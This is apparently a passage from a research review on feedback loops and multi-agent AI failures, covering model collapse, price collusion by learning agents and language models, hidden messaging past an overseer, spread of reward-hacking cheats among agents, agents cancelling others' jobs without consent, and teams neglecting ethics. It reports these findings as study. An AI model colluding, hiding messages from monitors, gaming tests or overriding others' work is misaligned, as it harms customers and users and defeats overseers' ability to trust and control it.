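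According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), retraining can settle even when a model strongly influences the data it learns from. Suppose clicks on a video depend 90% on the score a platform's model gave it and 10% on its quality. Each retrained score is then 0.9 times the old score plus 0.1 times the quality. With repeated retraining, the score converges to the quality, because the initial score matters less each round while quality contributes again every time.

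The self-correction in Hardt's model doesn't occur in police records. In the model, seeing one kind of case more often doesn't change the prediction for it. PredPol, however, counts crimes without dividing by the number of patrols, so sending more patrols to a district can raise its predicted crime. Hardt's result also requires some data on every kind of case, and a district with no patrols provides none.

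Retraining can still treat equal cases unequally if the model influences some of them more. Suppose two songs are equally good, and each one's new score is 0.1 for quality plus a share of its old score, 50% for one song and 80% for the other. By Hardt's formula, their scores settle at 0.2 and 0.5. If the artists came from different groups, the feedback alone would create a lasting disparity.

### When several models share an environment

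*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory of performative prediction to several models that influence one another's data. One example is navigation apps, whose forecasts jointly affect how long journeys take.

Suppose a road would have a 30-minute delay if no app warned drivers about it. For every minute of delay that an app forecasts, enough of its users avoid the road to cut the real delay by 0.4 minutes. Each app uses the latest real delay as its next forecast. With one or two apps, the forecasts settle. With three, if all of them forecast 15 minutes, the real delay is 12 minutes, and the following delays are 15.6, 11.3 and 16.5 minutes. The swings keep growing, even though all three apps have the same influence and each one's forecasts would settle if it were the only app.

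In the notation of Perdomo and colleagues, the condition that Narang and colleagues found for models with separate error measures is

Σᵢ (εᵢβᵢ / γᵢ)² < 1,

where εᵢ measures how much model *i*'s data respond to changes in all the models together. The square root of the sum is 0.4 with one navigation app, 0.8 with two and 1.2 with three. Failing the condition doesn't always cause instability, but in this example it does.

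*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies models that adjust gradually instead of retraining fully each round. The models settle if they adjust slowly enough relative to their combined influence on the data. But at any fixed speed, enough combined influence can produce chaos, in which a tiny change in the starting point leads to an unpredictably different path. The motivating example is hedge funds whose trades move the prices they forecast. Each new fund adds influence, so a market might become unstable even if no fund changes its model. As in Manheim's accidental steering, the threshold applies to the systems' combined influence, which no test of a single system measures.

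### What disappears when generative models learn from their own output

People publish text and images from generative models online, where developers may collect them to train later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "model collapse" for the degradation that can follow. In its early stage, models lose rare content. In its late stage, their output may bear little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

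A simple case needs only a list of numbers. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. Then draw 100 numbers from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat. The fit measures spread around the sample's own mean, which is closer to the sample than the true mean is, so it underestimates the variance by an average factor of 99/100. The expected variance after *t* rounds is

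0.99ᵗ × the original variance,

or about 37% of the original after 100 rounds. A typical run does worse and keeps only about 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the underestimate but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Random errors multiply from round to round, so equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value.

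Extreme values disappear first. In the original distribution, about 4.6% of numbers are more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean doesn't change, only about 0.1% are that far from the mean. The share within one original standard deviation of the mean rises from 68% to about 90%.

Rare kinds of text can disappear when models learn from other models' output. Suppose each model learns from 1,000 documents written by the one before. If one document in 100 is in some dialect, the next sample will almost certainly include it. If only one in 1,000 is, there is a 37% chance that the sample will contain none. If it contains none, later models can't recover the dialect unless someone adds new examples.

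Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained successive versions on text written by the previous one and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. When these versions got none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. The damage was minor when each version also got a random 10% of the original text. The researchers generated text by searching for likely continuations, which probably made rare wording disappear faster.

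*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this loss from the distortion that can build up when an unchanged model repeatedly rewrites a passage.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that researchers in most earlier experiments discarded old data each round, whereas developers usually add to what they have. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors on the original kind of story rose when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

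Having more data doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the old stories with an ever larger set of generated ones, performance still declined, though more slowly. Their mathematical analysis of a simpler model shows why the original data matter. If the first round adds one unit of error, later rounds add errors at these rates:

| Training data | Error added in round *i* | Approximate total after 100 rounds |
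|---|---|---|
| New output replaces old data | 1 | 100 |
| A growing set, all of it generated | 1/*i* | 5.2 |
| New output joins all earlier data | at most 1/*i*² | 1.6 |

The first two totals grow without limit, while the third never exceeds about 1.64.

A little real data also stabilizes the list of numbers. If ten of every 100 numbers come from the original distribution and 90 from the latest fit, the expected variance levels off at about 95% of the original instead of falling toward zero.

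Keeping all earlier data protects against runaway loss, but it also preserves the first model's mistakes for longer. Hardt analyzes how quickly real data correct that initial error when samples are unlimited. If each round uses 10% real data and 90% output from the latest model, 12% of the error remains after 20 rounds. If developers instead add the same mixture to a pool that keeps everything, the error eventually shrinks so slowly that halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already been completed.

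Developers may also be unable to train on everything they have kept. According to *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), Kazdan and colleagues found a gradual decline when each model trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. This falls between the two cases that Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared.

The dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* also cites Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that the term has several distinct definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether average error keeps growing, while Shumailov and colleagues also count the early loss of rare content. A model can therefore lose rare content even if its average error doesn't keep growing. In one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, a model that generated faces from accumulated data still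 varied their apparent gender but stopped producing details such as glasses. Its error also rose slowly, unlike that of the language models.

### Which groups lose

Average error can hide a loss that falls on a small group. In the simplest case that Shumailov and colleagues analyze, each model exactly reproduces the proportions in a finite sample of the previous model's output, so sampling is the only source of error. Eventually only one kind of content remains, and the chance that a given kind survives equals its original share. Content from a group that makes up 10% of the data therefore has a 90% chance of vanishing and a 10% chance of replacing everything else. Its expected share stays at 10% throughout, even though it is much more likely to disappear than the majority's content.

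A model that favors likely answers shifts the data toward what is already common. Suppose 60% of the nurses in a set of captioned photographs are women, and a model must caption new photographs in which the nurse's sex isn't visible. Always choosing "woman" gives the best accuracy. If the new captions make up half of the next dataset, 80% of its nurses will be labeled as women. A model that chose "woman" 60% of the time would make more mistakes but leave the proportion unchanged.

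In 2023, Taori and Hashimoto found that feedback amplifies a dataset's bias less when a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues fit this finding, since errors rose faster when they set the models to favor likely words more strongly. In 2024, Wyllie and colleagues found that feedback loops can reduce accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups even when the original data are unbiased.

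If developers use models to select training documents, AI–AI bias could add to the problem by making AI-written text a larger share of the training data than it is of the web.

### Models that learn from one another

Most of these experiments use a single line of models, each trained on output from the one before. *ForTIFAI* (2025), which reduces collapse by making training favor underrepresented outputs, also tests one model at a time and leaves mixed populations to later research. But a model trained on web data may learn from text generated by many competing models.

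In the example of the list of numbers, a population of models could slow the loss. Suppose ten models put their output into a common pool, and each then fits a new distribution to its own random sample of 100 numbers from the pool. The models' sampling errors differ, so one model keeps some of what another loses. The pool's expected variance falls by a factor of 0.999 a round instead of 0.99, and about 90% remains after 100 rounds. But the models become nearly alike after the first round, because they all learn from the same pool.

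Experiments with language models have found both effects. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed collection of text among several models and then trained them on their collective output. Collapse was faster when the text was divided among fewer models. They also considered whether there is an ideal amount of diversity, which seems plausible because adding models leaves each with less text to learn from. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* summarizes work by Vu and colleagues, who found that models trained repeatedly on one another's output become more similar.

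Which models learn from which may matter as much as how many models there are. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* cites a proof that this network determines which models collapse. A model can change slowly while still losing rare content, so the title's claim that a dominant supplier slows drift need not contradict the finding that concentration speeds up collapse.

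Convergence could affect people who depend on these systems before quality visibly declines. Two companies may start with different models that fail different users. If each model learns from the other's output, their errors may come to overlap, leaving fewer users with a working alternative. Researchers could test this by building a failure matrix after each round of training and checking whether systemic failure rises while average accuracy stays the same.

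### Evidence from systems in use

The evidence for these loops comes mostly from mathematics, simulations and laboratory training. The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac's work didn't use PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent reviews of predictive policing software are rare because vendors haven't released their raw data. In field experiments in Los Angeles, the racial and ethnic makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between predictive policing and the control condition. This is evidence against a large immediate effect on that makeup, but it doesn't show that the usual pattern of arrests was fair or rule out a loop that builds up over years.

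Evidence of model collapse is similarly limited. *Model Collapse* (2026), a history of the idea, reports that researchers have observed collapse mainly in experiments. Developers can filter out generated text and keep older human writing, so experiments that omit both steps are a poor guide to what will happen to commercial models. But a commercial model could improve on average while its knowledge of a rare dialect declined, and only a test of that dialect would reveal the loss.

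In one likely case from a deployed product, one Google system distorted another's predictions. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches and consistently predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame changes to Google's recommendation systems, which had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu. If this explanation is right, testing the flu model on searches from before the changes would not have exposed the problem.

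## How do AI agents fail when they deal with one another?

AI agents can each do their own job well and still fail together. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is wanted. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways. In conflict, agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Conflict in this sense includes failed sales as well as wars. In collusion, agents cooperate where people need them to compete, as sellers in a market should.

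Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't, and may have reasons to hide them |
| Network effects | A small change in a few agents or their connections changes how the whole group behaves, for example by letting an error spread |
| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of developers and users, favors agents with harmful traits |
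| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents that keep adapting to one another produce feedback loops and unpredictable swings |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss deals that would help everyone involved |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Links among agents create new ways to attack them |

An aligned agent, meaning one that acts on the values and preferences of its principal, can still fail in these ways because the result also depends on what other agents do. Two agents can share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Agents whose principals want different things can fail to reach a deal, as in the camera sale. Two pricing agents may be fully aligned with their firms and still raise prices for customers, who are not the principals of either agent. Hammond and colleagues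 expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but warn that greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse.

### Two rules for one ambulance

To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues simulated an ambulance coming up behind cars on a two-lane road. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, under which it should pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which it should pull over to the left. A second model described each scene in words, and the two copies then chose their moves. These copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without the extra training.

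Each trained copy followed the rule it had learned, so a test among cars with the same rule would have found no fault. But the researchers gave the copies contradictory rules and no way to confer, so the high failure rate is unsurprising. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that real driving involves complex sensors and continuous control. The experiment illustrates how conventions can clash, but it provides little evidence of how often real cars would block an ambulance. A car that followed the law of the country it was in would avoid this problem.

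### One agent each or one agent for everyone

Conflict often takes the form of a social dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off when each party makes the choice that is best for itself. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The table below shows how well two users with such assistants would do, with the first user's score given first.

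| | Second assistant books one table | Second assistant books every table it can |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant books one table | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First assistant books every table it can | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

AI agents can leave their users worse off even when each agent is perfectly aligned with its own user. When two assistants book tables for different users, each can gain its user one point by booking every table, whatever the other does. But if both do this, each user gets 2 points instead of the 3 they would get if neither did. In a 2024 test that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models shared resources such as a fishing lake, and even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of runs.

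Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested newer models in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. They compared a coordinator, which is one agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send one another messages. The coordinator did better in all four settings. The results for two Claude models in three of the settings were:

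| Setting and measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Programmers sharing test machines before a deadline: value of finished changes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Patients sharing a full clinic calendar: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

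In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip. One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honored it about twice as often as the team did.

Few of these failures resemble the rivalry over restaurant tables. In the computing setting, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the group bookings, someone had almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering only 47–67% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 bookings, 45.5% succeeded without any changes, compared with 73.1% when checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages.

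More communication didn't always help. For four of the five models, clinic teams that couldn't send messages did as well as or better than teams that could, though they could still share information through patients' notes. Stricter instructions, including one to give urgent patients a same-day appointment, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. Much of the original gap therefore came from agents' reluctance to move routine appointments, rather than from an unavoidable clash among patients.

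These cases would count as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition because the users wanted different things, but agents that don't act or don't read their messages could fail in the same way even if they shared a goal. The coordinator had two advantages, since it served everyone and had all the requests in one place. Researchers could separate the effects of these advantages by giving each team agent all the requests while leaving it responsible for only one user.

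Some agents acted at others' expense. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so a developer who measured only the total might favor agents that cancel other people's work.

### High prices without an agreement

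Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to do so if each expects its rival to punish a price cut. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round at a high price. One could undercut the other and earn 15 for a round, but the rival would then cut its own price for two rounds, leaving each with 4 a round. Over three rounds, the undercutter would earn 23 instead of 30. Undercutting is worthwhile only if the seller cares little about future earnings. If it values each round at 30% of the one before, undercutting is worth about 16.6 and holding the price is worth 13.9.

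In an influential 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs could learn to charge high prices by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price in each situation. A situation here means the prices that both sellers charged recently. After each round, the program updates its estimate for the price it chose:

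new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × highest estimate for the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ how much it values future profit. The program tries many prices at first and increasingly chooses the one with the highest estimate. Nobody told the two programs to cooperate, and they exchanged no messages, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. According to *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, the programs competed instead if they couldn't observe each other's prices or gave too little weight to the future. Both findings fit the idea that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

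*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the experiment and again found high prices, but only limited evidence of effective punishment. A single round of undercutting lost money in 92% of pairs of programs. But with the rival's strategy held fixed, a program's best available strategy would have raised its profit by 17.5% on average. The programs kept their prices high because they never tried that strategy. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that researchers call such collusion "spurious" and call it "genuine" only when rewards and punishments sustain the high prices.

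Customers pay the same inflated price whether collusion is spurious or sustained by punishment, but the remedy may differ. A program that searched harder for profitable price cuts might break up spurious collusion, but if punishment worked, there would be no profitable cuts to find. High prices also depended on the two programs having learned together. When *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* paired programs from separate runs without further learning, coordination fell by 80%.

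Q-learning may be a poor guide to commercial software, since *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) found no evidence that sellers widely use it. Many German gas stations, however, adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017 onward. Hammond and colleagues cite research finding that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. This suggests that pricing software can raise prices in real markets, though margins alone can't show whether the software used punishments.

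Language models can reach high prices without lengthy trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They told the agents to maximize long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or mentioning that the competitor was also an AI. The agents could communicate only through their prices, but they consistently charged more than competitive sellers would. They set higher prices when the instructions stressed profit than when the instructions also mentioned undercutting to sell more.

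In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price for a product that cost 1 to make was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The result therefore isn't unique to GPT-4, although both tests used a simple market with two sellers.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the plans that the GPT-4 agents wrote for themselves between rounds. They went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised its next price by 0.039 on average. A plan to undercut lowered it by 0.038. Each change is only about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and the cost, so avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation. When the two firms used different instructions, the one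 whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more than its rival, so a firm with cooperative software may be vulnerable to a more competitive one.

Agents can also collude by dividing a market. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the total supply determines the price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language-model firms selling several products tended to specialize in different ones, which reduced competition. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues repeated this experiment with six pairings of models, some from different companies, and tested each set of rules in 90 runs. With no rules against collusion, half the runs ended in severe collusion. Adding a written ban to the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. When a separate system monitored the market and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell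 to 5.6% of runs.

A firm therefore can't rely on telling its agent not to collude or asking whether it will. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it said no.

Collusion could also undermine safety measures in which one model checks another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 managed 26% of the time to pass hidden messages to another model without an equally capable overseer detecting them. The researchers had assigned it this task, so the result shows that it can communicate secretly, but not that it tends to.

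### When agents are too alike

Similar agents can have an advantage when they need to make the same choice. In the ambulance experiment, the two untrained copies of GPT-3.5 probably did well partly because they had the same habits. But similarity becomes a problem when agents have to choose differently, as when two delivery robots need separate charging points. If both robots run the same deterministic program on the same information, they will always choose the same point and fail. If each picks independently at random from *n* charging points, they will succeed with probability (n − 1)/n, which is half the time when there are two points.

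Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested both kinds of situation with 16 language models and 301 people. The task was to name something, such as a city or a color. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match a partner's answer or avoid matching it. Pairs gave the same answer at these rates:

| Pair | Any valid answer | Goal is to match | Goal is to differ |
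|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models adjusted their answers in the right direction but were much worse than people at avoiding a match. Pairing different models removed most of this disadvantage, and models that reason step by step before answering also did better. Only Gemma 3 27B failed to adjust when the goal was to differ. Two copies of it gave the same answer 93% of the time, about as often as when they were free to give any valid answer. A model did better if it first listed many answers and then picked one at random, but telling it that its partner was an identical copy had little effect on average.

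Training can preserve such similarity. In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove that two agents that start out identical and learn by the same gradual adjustments in a symmetric game remain identical. In games that reward the agents for choosing differently, they can learn to randomize but can't learn an arrangement in which one always yields to the other. A small difference between the agents may not be enough to change this.

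Shared information can make the problem worse. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents based on Anthropic's Haiku model chose between resource A, which could complete six jobs, and resource B, which could complete two. After a shared record showed that A was working again, all nine chose A in each of 24 trials, so they completed six jobs per trial and left B idle. A coordinated group would have completed eight, and agents choosing at random with the best possible odds would have averaged 7.4. Any one agent could have raised its chance of completing its job from two-thirds to certainty by switching to B.

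Similarity may instead help in a social dilemma. If the two restaurant assistants are identical and deterministic, they will either both book one table or both book every table, and their users do better when both book one. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists therefore think an agent should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent. But an agent that wrongly assumes such similarity could end up with the lowest score in the table.

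### How markets respond to crowding

If agents repeatedly make the same choice, higher prices and limited capacity may eventually push some of them elsewhere. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated this in a freight market where 50 AI agents hired trucks from 20 carriers for 30 days. Each agent ranked three carriers and got the first one with room for its load. A carrier that received more requests than it could handle raised its price the next day, by about 20% if demand was three times capacity. Customers' ratings also accumulated.

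On the first day, up to 76% of the GPT agents' requests went to one carrier, which was also the most common first choice of the Claude and Gemini agents. As its price rose, agents tried cheaper carriers that had no ratings yet, and those carriers then earned ratings. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that the models' shared preferences caused the initial crowding, but the market's rules determined how much of it lasted. The outcome varied widely between simulated sets of carriers.

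For GPT and Gemini, crowding also rose sharply when each agent's list grew beyond about ten carriers, while for Claude it stayed about the same. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third and doubled shippers' net benefit, but dividing the shippers among the three companies' models had no clear effect.

This last result seems to conflict with Ballestero and colleagues' finding that different models avoid each other more easily than copies do, but a difference between the tasks may explain this. When agents only need to choose different cities, no city is a better answer than another, so different models can have different habits. A carrier with a low price and a good record, however, appeals to any sensible shipper, so models from different companies may all choose it. Using models from several vendors then does little to prevent crowding, whereas learning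 that the carrier is nearly full gives each agent a reason to choose another.

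## How do errors and bad habits spread among AI agents?

In the freight market, the agents crowded onto one carrier because they had similar preferences from the start. But agents can also pick up mistakes and habits from one another. They exchange claims, instructions, conventions and examples of behavior, any of which can be wrong or harmful. If a hundred agents misbehave in the same way, they may have influenced one another, or they may share a disposition, as in a common-cause failure. Researchers can distinguish the two by running the same agents with and without contact, though they can seldom make this comparison for real incidents.

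### Errors along a chain

Suppose each agent in a chain passes on a fact correctly 98% of the time, and nobody corrects mistakes. The chance that the fact is still right after *n* steps is

0.98ⁿ,

or 82% after ten steps, 67% after 20 and 36% after 50. If a checker at each step caught half of the new errors, the figure after 50 steps would be about 60%.

Hammond and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts repeatedly, then tested whether questions about the original could still be answered correctly. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining facts at each step would have the same effect. The experiment used older models, so current ones may lose less.

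According to *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield found in 2023 that ChatGPT's retellings, like people's, favored negative information and information that fits stereotypes. They counted which original details survived, but not what the retellings added.

Even a slight preference of this kind can matter in a long chain. Suppose each retelling keeps a detail that fits a stereotype 95% of the time and one that contradicts it 85% of the time. After eight retellings, 66% of the first kind remain but only 27% of the second. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes a similar effect in people who learned an invented language from one another in turn. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it. In such chains, the agents share a bias, and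 contact between them amplifies it.

How far an error spreads also depends on who is connected to whom. In a chain, an error affects only the agents that come later, but if one agent writes instructions for fifty others, its error can reach all fifty at once. When agents copy one another, the spread depends on how many new copiers each copier produces. Suppose six new agents see each copier's work. If each has a 10% chance of copying a habit, a copier produces 0.6 new ones on average, and the habit dies out after an average of about 2.5 agents adopt it, including the first. At 25%, a copier produces 1.5 new ones on average, and the habit can keep growing until few new agents are left. It tends to spread more slowly where neighbors mostly see the same work, because fewer of the agents that see it are new.

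### Conventions and hidden preferences

Groups of agents can settle on a convention that nobody chose for them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language models played a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 agents and groups of 200 each came to use a single letter. The four models, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

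When the list contained the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on "A". Most agents also chose "A" on their first turn, so this result reflected a preference the agents already shared. With a list of ten letters that left out "A", two of the models showed no significant preference on their first turn, but their groups still settled on some letters much more often than others. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias.

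They looked for its source in games with only two letters, such as M and Q. An agent that had just matched its partner almost always repeated its letter, and one that had failed almost always switched. This pattern favors neither letter, but by the third round agents were treating the two differently. After one sequence of two failures, they chose M 85% of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this gave M more successes, which led more agents to use it.

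The single agents were therefore unbiased only when they had no history. A researcher could have found the preference by giving one agent invented histories and swapping the letters, without running a group. The interaction mattered because it produced those histories and then amplified the agents' uneven responses to them.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many dissenters it takes to overturn a convention. After a group had settled on one letter, they added agents that always used the other. A large enough minority converted everyone, while a smaller one left the group divided. They cite a comparable experiment with people in which the threshold was about 25%. Among language models, the threshold varied widely from one model to another, and it was higher when the group had settled on the letter it already tended to favor.

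### Cheating learned from teammates

Agents can also copy conduct that their instructions forbid. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counted once for each round they played. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited code written to fit particular tests, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

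Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it.

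After that, influence took over. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat by a teammate, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because a problem on which one agent cheats may also tempt its teammates. Vaid avoided this difficulty in later experiments by planting cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
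|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Agents could copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed, or because they learn from it how to pass the test. Vaid's results support both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, so approval mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. If a reviewer rejects a cheat but leaves it in the shared record, other agents may still learn from it how to cheat.

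Agents carried the habit over to a new problem within one conversation. When the record was empty, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so the notes passed on little of the habit.

Vaid built networks of 256 agents, including one planted agent that always cheated, to test how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the work of six neighbors, without labels. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached more agents when the links were random (34%) than when neighbors were also linked to one another (26%), as one would expect, but the experiment was too small to establish the difference. On a second problem,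 none of the 3,055 agents copied the planted cheater.

Some of the cheating in these networks may not have been copying. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing a record of six honest teammates failing, which gave them no cheat to copy. No agents cheated when the record was empty. The agents may have inferred from the failures that honest work wouldn't pass.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. With one unlabeled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

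Susceptibility also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found the opposite ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. One model's resistance in one setting is therefore weak evidence about its developer's other models or other tasks.

### When nobody checks the whole

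Sometimes good conduct fails to spread. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in which agents had different roles and a common goal. The tasks were two software projects and ten consulting assignments based on cases in which US agencies had acted against companies. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents served the client's business goals better than single agents did, but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely. Human raters scored the ethics of the consulting proposals from 0 to 1 without knowing whether a single agent or a team had written them. Single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and teams' proposals averaged 0.38.

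Agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, often contributed without considering ethics. Agents that raised concerns by email got no response, and the others then stopped writing to them. A team can therefore go ahead even if most of its members object. If a lone agent would refuse a request 70% of the time, ten agents deciding independently would all refuse only 3% of the time, so a team that works around objectors will almost always produce a proposal. However, copies of one model wouldn't decide independently, and refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores.

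With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consulting tasks and in one of the two software projects, but was unchanged in the other. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for the two GPT models they tested. One scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other had trouble following the team's procedures.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause using five Claude models. In their main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient. The goals conflict because catching that many cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The job was done either by a single agent or by a team in which a manager divided the work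 among eight programmers.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. A small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

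On average, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams' programs. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group is less likely to act because others could. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Among runs that were alike in these three respects, the gap was only 4 points.

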